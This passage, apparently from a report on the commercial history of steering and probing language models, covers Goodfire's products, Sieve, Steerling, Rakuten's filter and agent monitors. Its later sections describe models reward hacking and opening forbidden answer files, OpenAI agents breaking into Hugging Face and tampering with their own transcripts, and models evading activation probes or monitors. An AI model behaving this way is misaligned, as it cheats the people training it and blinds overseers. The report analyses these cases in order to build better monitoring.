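Only one of the five models often stopped partway through an answer to correct itself, so McKenzie and colleagues can't say whether size, design or training was responsible. They also steered the models toward topics unrelated to the question, strongly enough to ruin most first attempts. Steering that only slightly changes the tone might never cause a restart. Still, a company would find it hard to explain to a customer why its support bot stopped halfway through an answer to say it had made a mistake. If larger models turn out to do this more, steering will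 become less predictable as models improve.

Goodfire had trained its SAE for the 70B model on layer 50, but in the same experiment, adding the SAE's directions at layer 33 gave better results. If Goodfire's product, Ember, steered at layer 50, it may not have been using the best layer.

### Broad traits and specific requests

Studies of steering vectors in general, most of which don't involve SAEs, help explain why the results vary so much. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) sorted requests by how specific they were. Steering could match or beat prompting on the broadest requests but fell further behind as requests became more specific, while prompting performed about equally well at every level. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering matched or beat prompting at producing personality traits but did much worse at imitating public figures, which requires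 knowledge. Steered output was also less coherent, with an average score of 49.3 compared with about 88 for prompting.

A business usually wants several changes at once, in more than one kind of text, and can add each request to a prompt as another line. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors made from prompts that asked for a style. Their effects dropped significantly when the model was writing summaries or emails. Combining up to four vectors weakened the traits and made the text less coherent, whichever method was used to combine them.

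The most promising approach has been to imitate how prompts change a model's activations. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats a prompt as a kind of steering and finds that its effect varies from token to token, whereas ordinary steering applies the same strength to every token. Steering trained to vary its strength in the same way compared well with prompting on *AxBench* and on personas, but prompting remained better for complex instructions.

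There is little evidence on large models. The largest model in any of the SAE tests described here is Llama 3.3 70B, and Goodfire's demonstration with the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 included no comparison. The few differences by model size are mixed. Relative to the prompt, Auto Steer lowered accuracy by 13.5 points on the 70B model and 19.9 on the 8B model. But prompting improved with model size in *AxBench*, which leaves less room for steering to do better.

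### Where steering could still beat a prompt

Fine gradation is the advantage that Ho put first when he was selling Ember, and researchers have now measured it, though not for SAE features. *DIAL* (2026), from a group at universities in Singapore and at MIT, starts from a familiar annoyance: a user who writes "keep it short" can't say how short. The method runs the model once with the instruction and once without, and mixes the two sets of probabilities for the next token:

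p(level a) ∝ p(without)^(1 − a) × p(with)^a

At a = 1 this is ordinary prompting, while lower values weaken the instruction and higher values strengthen it. For example, if an answer has a 10% chance of ending at a certain point without the instruction and a 40% chance with it, the chance is about 21% at a = 0.5 and 80% at a = 2. To avoid running the model twice for every token, the researchers trained a small add-on that edits the activations to imitate the mixture in a single run. With the add-on, the score for a requested concept rose steadily with the chosen level, and the model ran at 96–99% of its normal speed.

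This improves on a plain prompt for anyone who wants to adjust the strength of a behaviour. But the add-on learns from the prompted model, so *DIAL* is closer to adjustable prompting than to Goodfire's product. *DIAL* explains that ordinary steering lacks such control because people fit it to examples that either show a behaviour or don't, with nothing in between. An SAE feature doesn't learn from intermediate examples of a behaviour either, and in Goodfire's pirate test the style appeared abruptly at a strength of about 0.5.

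Steering might also help with behaviour that is hard to describe, because a customer can supply examples instead. The best evidence comes from *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026), a study from the Japanese office-equipment maker Ricoh. The task was to deepen a discussion by asking one of seven types of question, such as a question about causes, evidence or alternatives. On Gemma 2 9B, steering with up to 100 SAE features beat a written instruction on five of the seven types. The biggest difference was for questions about the scope of a claim, where steering produced the right type 92.5% of the time and the prompt 25.5%. The answers stayed fluent and well formed.

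This is the best result here for SAE steering, but the comparison favoured steering. Morise built each steering vector from at least 10,000 example questions, which a language model had filtered by type. The same model then graded the results, so the vectors reflected its idea of a question about scope, while the prompt had to describe that idea in words. Morise also reported the best of 34 combinations of settings at each of two layers. On Llama 3.1 8B the results were mixed, with the prompt far ahead for questions about causes (85.5% against 44.0%) and steering far ahead for questions about evidence (85.0% against 54.5%). The study shows that examples can convey some requests better than a sentence can, but not whether a longer prompt containing a few of those examples would have done as well.

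An operator might also want steering because users can't talk the model out of it. So far the direct evidence is the conversation with Golden Gate Claude and one experiment by McKenzie and colleagues. They added a line to the prompt telling a steered Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic. The model then restarted in 31.7% of its answers and improved in 14.8%, about four times as often as before. So a contrary instruction weakens steering, but most answers still showed no successful restart. Those answers were also useless to anyone asking the question, and the experiment did not compare steering with an equally firm system prompt.

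Jailbreaks are a more realistic test because the user is trying to defeat the operator's settings. Morise steered a model away from harmful answers and raised its safety scores on jailbreak prompts without making the text less fluent. However, the paper compared the method only with other kinds of steering.

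## Other attempts to sell or give away steering

In December 2024, the month Goodfire launched Ember, a small San Francisco company called Tilde Research reported that steering solved a customer's problem after prompting failed. Its system, Sieve, is the strongest case for feature steering on a real task, although it never became a product. Later, Goodfire let people paint with the features of an image model, and a startup called Guide Labs trained a language model with steering built in.

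### Sieve and the forbidden regexes

The customer was Benchify, a young company that used a language model to write fuzz tests. A fuzz test feeds a program many generated inputs to see whether any break it. Benchify wanted the tests written without regular expressions (regexes), compact patterns for matching text. For example, the regex `\d{3}-\d{4}` matches three digits, a hyphen and four digits. Regexes are common in ordinary code, so a model trained on that code tends to produce them.

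Benchify's prompt also contained many other requirements, and it was so long and complicated that models had trouble following all of them, according to *Sam Marks's Shortform*, a set of posts by an interpretability researcher who was not involved in the work. When the company changed the prompt to stop the regexes, the model started misbehaving in other ways. Benchify had also tried having a second model rewrite the answers, but had given up on that.

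Sieve used SAE features both to detect regexes and to steer away from them. Simplified to a single feature with direction d, a threshold t and a push of size a, the rule looks like this:

x′ = x − a d, if f(x) > t

x′ = x, otherwise

Sieve steers only when the regex feature is active, so it changes nothing while the model is writing a loop or a comment. Where a regex is likely, the model was about to break the rule anyway, so a clumsy correction does less harm. Golden Gate Claude and Auto Steer applied their changes throughout an answer, even where the model had been doing fine. Ember's conditional steering worked on the same principle as Sieve, but Goodfire demonstrated it with a pirate who talked about whales.

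Marks was surprised by how few side effects Sieve had. In most cases he would have expected written instructions to be more precise than steering, since one can usually add detail until they describe exactly the right behaviour, but in this case the instructions already had too much detail.

The developers also compared the SAE features with probes trained on examples they had put together themselves. The features did better at both detecting regexes and steering. Good examples are hard to collect for this task. For instance, code that contains regexes usually also handles text, so a probe may learn to detect text handling instead. But Marks called the difficulty "tricky and annoying" rather than fundamental, and thought there was about a 30% chance that the developers had been unlucky with their data. Someone skilled at generating examples might have trained a better probe.

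Readers of his posts suggested a much simpler method, in which Benchify would use ordinary software to throw away any test that contained a regex and then ask the model for another. The developers admitted that they hadn't considered this and that it would probably work well.

How much steering saves depends on the number of rules the model has to follow. If a model breaks one rule in 10% of its attempts, it needs 1.11 attempts on average to produce a usable answer. Steering that cuts the failures to 1% lowers this to 1.01, an improvement hardly worth paying for. With 20 such rules, each broken independently, the same steering lowers the average from 8.2 attempts to 1.2. A customer with 20 rules would therefore save a lot of computing, provided that the 20 sets of steered features didn't interfere with one another. Benchify's prompt had apparently fixed everything except the regexes, so Benchify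 was closer to the one-rule case.

Retrying also requires a check that software can do. No simple program can tell whether a reply is condescending, and the developers said they were looking for tasks of that kind at other companies. Steering would have less competition on such tasks, but its success would also be harder to show.

Benchify never put Sieve into production. One of the developers said they had left it as a case study because the company was busy with parts of its software that didn't involve machine learning. The demonstration also ran on a software library that suits research but is slow at serving customers. The one company known to have had the problem didn't consider the solution urgent, though this doesn't mean that the steering failed.

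Tilde seems to have moved on. The announcements collected in Distill Intelligence's *Latest Tilde Research News & Updates* include a study of how models attend to long texts and free software for training and running certain large models faster. They include no steering product. (The list is a weak guide, since it mixes in news about a Latvian translation company with the same name.)

Marks guessed that problems like Benchify's would go away as larger models got better at following detailed instructions, though he thought jailbreaks might be an exception. His guess fits the results from *AxBench*, where prompting worked much better on the larger model but SAE steering did not.

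Sieve also had an easy kind of rule to enforce, because the model only had to avoid something. *From Golden Gate Bridge to Broken JSON* describes an attempt to use steering to enforce a stricter rule, that output must be valid JSON, a format programs use to exchange data. A single missing bracket makes JSON unreadable. The author's model produced invalid JSON 3–4% of the time, and steering didn't fix it. A push in one direction may make text look more like JSON, but it can't specify which bracket comes next. Developers can already get valid JSON from software that blocks any token that would break the format.

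### Painting with features

Goodfire's Paint with Ember was a public web app for making pictures. Users painted concepts, such as a horse or a grassy field, onto a canvas divided into 16 by 16 patches. The app then set the strength of the matching features at those patches inside SDXL-Turbo, an image model. Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* explains that the app steered an early layer, where the model determines the main contents of the foreground and background.

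This is a better use of steering than most, because the layout of a picture is easier to paint than to describe. One stroke can replace "a boat on the left, fairly small, a bit above the middle". The features could also be surprisingly adaptable. When the developers painted "hands on one's face in distress" onto a monkey, the monkey put its paws to its face instead of growing human hands.

Single features were too narrow for most users, though. The SAE had 10,240 features, but none represented a whole cat's head. There were separate features for cat eyes, for the fur around a cat's face and for close-ups of cats, and painting with only the strongest one produced a strange creature. Goodfire therefore grouped features that were active together in a given picture, usually into three to eight groups, and had another model name each group. Someone looking for "formal tone" in a language model's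 catalogue may face the same problem without knowing it, because a missing part is much harder to notice in a tone than in a picture of a cat.

Goodfire also found that results were hard to predict when the prompt and the painting conflicted. In user tests, people enjoyed the app more when the prompt controlled only the style, so the company limited prompts to that. Steering and prompting therefore did different jobs, and neither had to outperform the other.

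Goodfire gave the app away, released the SAE behind it and announced neither a price nor a paying customer. It presented the app partly as a first step towards similar scientific tools that might let a researcher "paint" a molecule. Other researchers had already trained SAEs on the same image model, and the free online demo for *One-Step is Enough* also lets visitors paint features onto a picture. Goodfire's app is no longer running, and no commercial version ever appeared.

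### A model built to be steered

Guide Labs starts with a list of named concepts and trains the model to use them, instead of adding an SAE to a finished model and labeling the resulting features. Guide Labs says it raised $9.3 million in seed funding, led by Initialized Capital. In February 2026 it released Steerling-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters.

Just before choosing its words, Steerling splits its activation h into three parts:

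h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is a weighted sum of about 33,000 labelled concepts. The second, u, is a weighted sum of about 100,000 concepts that the model learned without labels, and ε is the remainder. The model's score for each possible word is the sum of the contributions from these parts, so anyone can calculate exactly how much a concept added to a word's score. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that more than 84% of the contribution comes from the two groups of concepts.

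Guide Labs labelled each short chunk of training text with the concepts that appeared in it and trained the model to predict those labels. Each labelled concept has its own direction, which affects which words the model outputs. Steering adds that direction to the activations, as with an SAE, but nobody has to estimate it first.

The company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), also describes a way to avoid the tedious search for a good steering strength. The method finds the word whose score a concept raises most, then sets the strength so that this largest effect is the same for every concept. If the target is 10, a direction that raises its top word's score by 0.5 per unit gets a strength of 20, and one that raises it by 2 per unit gets a strength of 5. Jørgensen and Hansen had needed 400 test answers per feature to choose a strength. But the method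 accounts only for the direct effect on the final scores, and Steerling also adds the direction at several earlier layers, where later layers can strengthen or weaken it.

The design also makes one kind of side effect visible. Subtracting a concept lowers the scores of words that point the same way as its direction and raises the scores of words that point the opposite way. When the researchers subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They fixed this by lowering only the scores of words that point the same way as the concept and leaving the others unchanged. Someone steering an ordinary model may get the same side effect and have no easy way to find its cause.

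*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* goes too far in saying that steering is impossible in other existing models. Golden Gate Claude was online almost two years before Steerling's release.

### Does the built-in version work better?

Guide Labs' own test covered 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Another model graded each text on how strongly it expressed the concept and on its quality. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score by 16%, from 1.633 to 1.371. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) combines the two steered scores into a harmonic mean of 0.997 and concludes that there is no serious trade-off between concept expression and quality.

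Nguyen's 0.997 isn't comparable with the 0.894 for prompting in *AxBench*. *AxBench* took the harmonic mean for each answer, while Nguyen's number comes from combining the two overall averages, which hides answers that failed on one grade. If the grades ran from 0 to 2 in whole steps, as in *AxBench*, at least 22% of the steered texts didn't express the concept at all. The test also didn't include a prompted model, and a fair comparison with one would have been difficult because this version of Steerling had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

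Basu and colleagues tested Steerling on the medical triage cases they had used with Qwen. Of 132 hazardous cases written by a doctor, the unsteered model caught 47 and missed 85. Oddly, the best result from changing hazard-related concepts came when they were set to zero, which corrected 17 of the misses but lost 25 of the 47 correct answers. Setting randomly chosen concepts to zero corrected 26 misses and lost 29 correct answers.

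This is probably weak evidence about steering, though it looks terrible for Steerling. The model flagged 35% of all the hazardous cases and 30% of the harmless ones, so it could barely tell them apart to begin with. Nearly all of its concept strengths were already below 0.01, so setting 20 of them to zero can't have changed much. The model also chose its words partly at random, so a tiny disturbance could change its answer. If it had guessed again at the same overall rate, it would have corrected about 30 misses and lost about 30 correct answers, which is close to what happened with the random concepts. The experiment does show that adjustable concepts can't supply medical judgement that a model lacks.

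A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises another objection. It describes the model as basically a text generator with an SAE attached before the output. The author worries that training the SAE to match labels could make the model look interpretable while the named concepts have no real effect on its decisions. The additive design partly answers this, because a concept's contribution goes into the word scores. But the model could still learn to pass other information through a concept labelled "wildlife". To reduce this risk, Guide Labs used the correct labels in place of the model's own concept estimates for part of the training.

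In June 2026 Guide Labs put an instruction-following version of Steerling into Clarity, a chatbot with a steering button. It is a research preview, available by invitation to companies that want to work with Guide Labs on their own applications. Users can search for a concept, amplify or suppress it, and compare the new answer with the old one. In the launch example, amplifying "Marine Sea Life" adds fish to an answer about African animals.

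Plant and Guo (2026) concede in *Introducing Clarity* that changing the prompt can often achieve the same result as amplifying a concept. Their stronger claim is that suppressing a concept can keep something out of an answer even when the prompt is written to elicit it. When they asked for a description of a computer scientist, the chatbot described a man. After they suppressed a concept called "Person-Role Nouns", it gave a gender-neutral description. They concluded from this that one could be more confident in using the chatbot for hiring.

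One description is very little evidence for that. Anthropic's "gender bias awareness" feature had shown that a plausible setting can make measured bias worse, and changing how a model describes an imaginary person doesn't show how it would judge real applicants. Even with labels built in from the start, the concept that worked was about words for people's roles rather than gender. Suppressing those words might cause trouble in a tool that has to discuss jobs.

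Guide Labs is still active. Its blog has a post from 29 October 2026 about running its kind of model, and another from June about editing data on single cells. But it hasn't announced a price for Clarity or named a customer that uses steering. Its method also needs a model trained for the purpose, and Guide Labs compared Steerling with models such as Llama 2 7B, which came out in 2023. A buyer would have to give up several years of progress in models to get steering. A large AI company could avoid that by adding the concepts to its next model, which Guide Labs estimates would take under 1% of the parameters, but none has said it will.

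### What free features leave to sell

Anyone can steer an ordinary open model without paying for features, because Goodfire gave away the SAEs behind Ember. Neuronpedia, which supplied the Eiffel Tower feature, offers free steering and hosts the results of Karvonen and colleagues' *SAEBench*, a comparison of hundreds of openly released SAEs.

A seller could still claim that its SAEs are better than the free ones, but would have trouble proving it. *SAEBench* found that improvements on the usual technical measures don't reliably lead to better results in practical tests. A customer would need to see the paid features outperform the free ones on its own task.

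A fast, reliable service is harder to get for free. Neuronpedia is useful for trying out a feature, but a business needs the steered model to answer thousands of customers, perhaps each with different settings. The readers who discussed Sieve thought it would be tricky to fit steering into efficient serving software. One workaround is to add an almost empty layer that only applies the change. Standard software can then run the model like any other, although this works best when every customer gets the same setting.

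Even for such a service, a company like Goodfire couldn't charge much. Many firms already host Llama models, and the extra price for a steered one can't be much higher than the cost of having a competent engineer attach a free SAE, which a large customer would pay only once.

### Personality settings in ordinary chatbots

Most people who want a warmer or briefer chatbot can adjust it themselves, without an engineer. In late 2024 Anthropic gave Claude users a choice of writing styles, such as formal or concise, and let them create their own from a writing sample or a description. A year later OpenAI added settings to ChatGPT for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headings and lists. Users could choose more, less or the default for each, and combine these settings with a ready-made personality.

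A custom Claude style comes from written instructions, so it is a form of prompting. OpenAI described its settings by their effect on ChatGPT's answers, not as changes to features inside the model. Few users would care which method produced the style they chose. Anthropic and OpenAI can also train their models to respond well to style requests, which a startup steering another company's finished model can't do.

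These settings cover much of what Ho imagined sliders doing for Ember's end users. They offer only a few options, whereas a steering strength can take any value, but Goodfire's pirate test had shown that more values don't always mean more usable styles.

A business that builds its own product can't rely on the settings in a personal ChatGPT account, but it can put a similar request in its system prompt. The remaining customers for steering are therefore businesses whose prompts are already overloaded, as Benchify's was, and whose rules are too vague for software to check.

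## What customers bought instead: monitoring and training tools

Goodfire's best-documented work for a business was for Rakuten, the Japanese online retailer that was one of Ember's first partners. Rakuten wanted to filter personal data out of the messages people sent to its AI agent. Goodfire built a filter that finds such data in a model's activations, which had no effect on how the agent wrote. In 2026 Goodfire went on to sell a monitor for AI agents and Silico, a platform for investigating and retraining models.

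### Rakuten's filter for personal data

Every message to Rakuten's agent would pass through the filter, so it had to be fast and cheap. It also had to catch as much personal data as possible in both English and Japanese. Goodfire had no access to Rakuten's real messages, because nobody wanted to use customers' private details for training. It trained the filter on messages written by a language model instead, and hoped that it would work on real ones.

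Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, published in October 2025, describes the design. A copy of Llama 3.1 8B, the "sidecar", runs beside the model that answers the user and processes each message without replying. An SAE converts the sidecar's layer 12 activation for each token into the strengths of 32,768 features. A classifier then sorts the token into one of five classes: personal name, address, phone number, email address or none of these.

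The filter is therefore a probe, which reads activations and leaves the model unchanged. It uses only the SAE's encoder, because the decoder's directions are needed for steering but not for detection. A mistake can let a phone number through or remove a harmless word, but it can't make the agent worse at chemistry, as Auto Steer could.

Goodfire compared the SAE probe with probes trained on raw activations and with DeBERTa, a much smaller language model it had fine-tuned for the task. The main measure was recall, the share of the personal data that each method found. On Rakuten's real messages, the SAE probe had higher recall than the raw probes, and its performance dropped less from synthetic to real data. It matched DeBERTa at marking the exact boundaries of each item, but DeBERTa did better when marking half of an item was enough.

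Both measures fall somewhat short of what a privacy officer would want. The exact measure penalises a filter for removing one word too many, which does little harm, and the looser one counts it as a success when the filter hides only half of a phone number.

Goodfire acknowledged that in some contexts customers should choose a fine-tuned model over its probe. It argued for probes on the grounds that they make it easier to add categories later. If Rakuten also wanted to detect passport numbers, it would have to train DeBERTa further and check that it still detected addresses, or run a second model. Adding a probe leaves the existing ones unchanged and requires almost no extra computation to run, because the sidecar has already computed the activations.

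Goodfire said the filter was also about 10 times cheaper than having GPT-5 Mini check each message, and 500 times cheaper than using Claude Opus 4.1, with comparable accuracy. Its customer page gives the lower figure as 15. But the saving comes from using a small sidecar model, so a probe on raw activations would save just as much.

When Goodfire prompted Llama 3.1 8B to find the personal data, the model got an F1 score of 51%, while the probe on its activations got 96%. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, and precision is the share of flagged items that really are personal data. The comparison was uneven because the probe had learned from labelled examples, and Goodfire says that fine-tuning the model can also work. Still, the result resembles what Basu and colleagues found with medical emergencies, where a probe detected hazards that the model's answers missed. In their study,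 steering mostly failed to get that information into the answers. Rakuten didn't need the information in the model's answers, since the filter could act on the probe's output directly.

### Why the SAE coped with bad data

Goodfire tested how the probes handled bad labels by corrupting between 1% and 50% of the labels on personal data in the training set. The SAE probes generally outperformed the raw ones, even in English, where raw probes had done better on clean data.

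The likely explanation is that the SAE gives a classifier fewer ways to learn something false. A raw activation in this model has 4,096 numbers, and few of them mean much alone. A flexible classifier can usually find a combination that fits the wrong labels, or the quirks of machine-written messages, but doesn't work on other data. An SAE learns its features from ordinary unlabelled text, and only a few are active on each token. A feature that responds to surnames still does so when someone has mislabelled a few surnames as addresses.

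Goodfire hasn't established this. The company suggests that the gap between its synthetic and real data may have been larger than in earlier studies. It also used a smaller SAE than most, with 8 features for every number in the activation instead of 32, and judged single tokens instead of whole prompts. Much of its text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support.

The tests with corrupted labels also favoured the SAE in two ways. First, Goodfire used a random forest for both kinds of probe in nearly all of these tests, whereas in the main comparison it tried three types of classifier and used the best for each probe. A random forest checks one number at a time, such as whether feature 512 is above 0.3. This suits SAE features but is a poor way to read raw activations, where a concept is a direction across thousands of numbers. Second, the corrupted labels only confused one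 kind of personal data with another. In practice, labelling someone's name as harmless is a more damaging mistake.

### Simpler probes usually do as well

Goodfire was surprised that the SAE probe had won. Earlier in 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues had found that probes on SAE features don't usually outperform probes on raw activations. That March, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAE probes also carried over less well to new kinds of text, and announced that it would give SAE research lower priority. The decision was of some importance because many other researchers, including the *AxBench* team, used SAEs that DeepMind had trained and given away.

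Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a wider disappointment. Teams that mapped the same model got different features, and features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. When researchers tried to use the maps for practical work such as lie detection, they generally did no better than with simpler methods.

By February 2026 Goodfire was saying something similar. According to the notes to its interview with Latent Space, SAE features sometimes do worse than classifiers trained on raw activations at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data. Detecting personal data was the Rakuten task, so Goodfire evidently didn't expect to repeat that success everywhere.

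Goodfire's later work on detection relies less on SAEs. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) looks for reward hacking, which means getting a good score in a way the developer didn't intend, such as stealing the answer key. The researchers computed a single direction by comparing average activations on simple synthetic code examples, which is the standard way to make a steering vector and doesn't require an SAE. They then found the internet passages that activated the direction most strongly, including two about cheating: one described computers designed to be fast only during speed tests, and the other described a model that hid information in an image for later use.

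Goodfire used the signal to build probes, which caught cases that a language model reading the written reasoning had missed. It also reported reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts by three leading open models on three benchmarks, but it seems to define the term broadly. Its examples include copying a remembered solution, but also recognising that a task is a test and reasoning about hidden checks, neither of which is necessarily cheating.

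Sarfati's *Reading an impending file overwrite inside GLM-5.3-Flash before the command is written* looks at coding agents told not to alter existing files. Just before the model writes a command, one weighted sum of its activations indicates whether the command will change a file that existed before the agent started. It did so for most of the commands where the model had written no reasoning, and it outperformed every method that relied on the reasoning text.

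Goodfire proposed using the reward-hacking direction as an alarm, either to pause a training run or to find and repair broken tasks that reward cheating. A person then decides what to do, and the signal only has to accurately reflect what is happening inside the model. The same direction could be used for steering by adding it to the model's activations or subtracting it, but the change would also have to produce the desired effect.

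### The Baseten monitor and its false alarms

In October 2026 Goodfire released a monitor for users of Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. Baseten was a sensible partner because it has access to the activations that a probe needs.

How useful such a monitor is depends on how often agents misbehave. Suppose, for illustration, that it catches 94% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 8.7% of safe ones. If a share r of all sessions is bad, the share of alarms that are real is:

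0.94 r / (0.94 r + 0.087 (1 − r))

The table works this out for 10,000 sessions.

| Bad sessions | Caught | Missed | Safe sessions flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.1%) | 9 | 1 | 869 | 1% |
| 100 (1%) | 94 | 6 | 861 | 10% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 940 | 60 | 783 | 55% |
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,700 | 300 | 435 | 92% |

A business whose agents mostly answer emails and update spreadsheets would hope to be in one of the first two rows of the table. At a rate of 1%, nine out of ten alarms are false, and staff who check them will soon be tempted to stop checking. If reward hacking is anywhere near as common as Goodfire says, a company training a model is more likely to be near the bottom of the table. The probe would be far more useful to that company, because nearly every alarm would be worth investigating.

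False alarms also affect how much a monitor saves. Suppose a monitor costs $51 to run over 1,500 sessions, and having a cheap language model check every step costs $233. If 1% of the sessions were bad, the monitor would flag about 143. Reviewing each for five minutes would take a person about 12 hours, which would easily cost more than the $182 saved. The language model would have false alarms too, so this review cost doesn't make it the better choice. A customer could also pass only the flagged sessions to the language model. At the same price per session, this would add about $22, for a total of $73, less than a third of $233.

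Even a second check would be a big job for the largest AI companies. Goodfire notes that Anthropic's investigation of a series of cybersecurity incidents covered 481 million transcripts. A monitor that wrongly flagged 8.7% of them would produce about 42 million false alarms. The developer could reduce that number by setting a stricter threshold, but the monitor would then miss more bad sessions.

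Demand for monitoring is much stronger than demand for steering ever was. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. Some of the models tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Inc. Russia reports that the startup programme Y Combinator has funded 106 companies connected with agent monitoring, and that the startups Braintrust, LangChain and Judgment Labs have raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of the market doesn't depend on reading activations. For example, Apollo Research, another of Ember's early partners, sells a tool called Watcher that checks a coding agent's next action before it happens.

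The same report quotes people who doubt that customers need anything as elaborate as Goodfire's method. Zack Korman, who runs a monitoring company called Embroidery, considers a model's written reasoning the most reliable sign of trouble, since the agents' own notes in the July incident contained plans to manipulate evidence. Simon Willison, who had enjoyed Golden Gate Claude, worries that a model might notice that another model is watching it and try to deceive the monitor. He would rather have detailed logs of network activity and ordinary tools for analysing them.

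Willison's worry is partly an argument for probes, because activations would be harder for a model to fake than notes. But if an agent contacts a forbidden server, a network log records the contact directly, while a probe can only estimate a probability.

### Silico

Goodfire launched Silico in April 2026 for people who build models. Its main component is an agent that plans and runs interpretability experiments, reports the results and learns from them over time. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* calls it a "model neuroscientist". For example, a developer whose model has started flattering users might ask the agent to find which training examples caused this and then test a correction.

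MIT Technology Review's *This startup’s new mechanistic interpretability tool lets you debug LLMs* reports that Goodfire wants to use interpretability to help design models as well as to audit finished ones. This would serve different customers from Ember, which was for app developers who wanted to change a model somebody else had built. Most of them could do that with a prompt. A team that trains its own models already has access to their activations and often has problems that no prompt can solve. For example, a model that reads medical scans may have learned to rely on the wrong part of the image, and it may not accept text instructions.

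Goodfire charges for Silico by the user, whereas it charged for Ember by the token. Silico began as an internal tool, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, and costs enterprise customers $1,000 a month per user. A customer would have had to process more than 500 million tokens a month with Ember's larger model to spend $1,000. Projects in which Goodfire's engineers work with a client can easily cost seven figures. The analyst firm Verdantix says individual researchers can download Silico for macOS and companies can install it on their own infrastructure.

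The price of those projects suggests that customers place much of the value on the expertise of Goodfire's staff. With Silico, Goodfire is trying to sell that expertise without sending the staff. It is hard to tell from outside whether the agent is good enough to replace them, because Goodfire's product pages report successes from its own research without separating the agent's work from that of its engineers.

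On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Goodfire, whose researchers will work inside the company and use Silico to analyse its models. Their main job is to monitor and debug training runs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz approved of the four choices but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators. Goodfire's agreement shows that OpenAI wants to try Silico, but gives little indication of what it would pay as an ordinary customer.

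### Rewarding a model for what happens inside it

Goodfire's larger ambition is to use a model's internal signals during training. Developers normally shape a model's behaviour by choosing its training examples and rewarding good answers, and hope it learns what they intended. Latent Space describes Goodfire's view of this approach as "slurping supervision through a straw". The reward shows that an answer was good, but not which of the many things that produced it were good.

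An early test dealt with hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Goodfire published it in February 2026 as *Features as Rewards*. While the model writes, a probe uses its activations to flag claims that are likely to be false. The model can then withdraw or correct a flagged claim, and probes score the correction. Those scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. Normally a second language model would have to judge each correction, perhaps after searching the web.

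After this training, Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, was 58% less likely to hallucinate. That figure includes the effect of running the probes beside the finished model, so a customer who kept only the retrained weights should expect a smaller improvement. Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* reports that each intervention costs about a ninetieth as much as using a language model as the judge. It also reports no loss on standard benchmarks, whereas Auto Steer had lowered exam accuracy.

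On 5 November 2026 Goodfire presented a related method for reward hacking. Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, describes one of the experiments. The researchers gave models a series of maths puzzles and a file containing the answers, and told them not to open the file. Under ordinary training, the models learned to look almost every time. The researchers then used a probe to penalise them for it. In its simplest form, such a reward would look like this:

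R = C − λ p

Here C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the model is cheating, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose p is 0.9 when the model looks at the file and 0.05 when it doesn't. With λ at 1, the reward is 0.1 for looking and −0.05 for an honest failure, so a model that can't solve the puzzle does better by cheating. With λ at 2, the rewards are −0.8 and −0.1, so it does better by failing honestly.

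A model can also raise this reward by lowering p while still cheating. If training changes the activations so that the probe no longer detects the cheating, the model will keep opening the file and receive the full reward, leaving the developer with a dishonest model and a probe that doesn't work. In the puzzle experiment, anyone can check for this by seeing whether the model opened the file. But that check could supply the penalty without the probe, just as Benchify could have discarded tests with regexes. The probe is most useful where no such check exists, and its failure would also be hardest to notice there.

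Goodfire says the method sharply reduces cheating, and that in early tests it could also reduce flattery and medical-image models' reliance on misleading clues. Goodfire has so far tried it only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones. Thomas Fel, a co-author of the paper, expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make the signals easier to read. Larger models may also be better at evading a probe.

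Very little of this is feature steering. The probe's signal affects the model's weights during training, and the trained model then runs like any other, with no direction added to its activations. This avoids several of Ember's problems. Customers don't have to choose a steering strength for each message, and they can use ordinary serving software. However, they lose the ability to turn the behaviour down later, which had been steering's main advantage over fine-tuning.

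Goodfire still does some steering in its research. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* is mainly about collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model, but it also covers steering Kimi K2 Thinking mid-reasoning. The closest thing to a practical use is in materials science, where Goodfire fed signals from inside a generative model back into its search and got about 30% more viable candidates with the desired properties. Chemists can test those candidates by other means, so an occasional bad one does little harm.

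In its February 2026 funding announcement, reprinted in SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), Goodfire still gave adjusting a reasoning model's internal concepts as an example of interpretability. One of its investors, quoted in the announcement, praised the company for making it possible to "truly steer what models learn", but he was talking about training.

### If the neurons were readable all along

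Rakuten's filter still needed an SAE, and Silico's product page offers to break a model down into interpretable features. In October 2026 Goodfire's own Nick Cammarata argued that a model's neurons may already provide much of that breakdown. He estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

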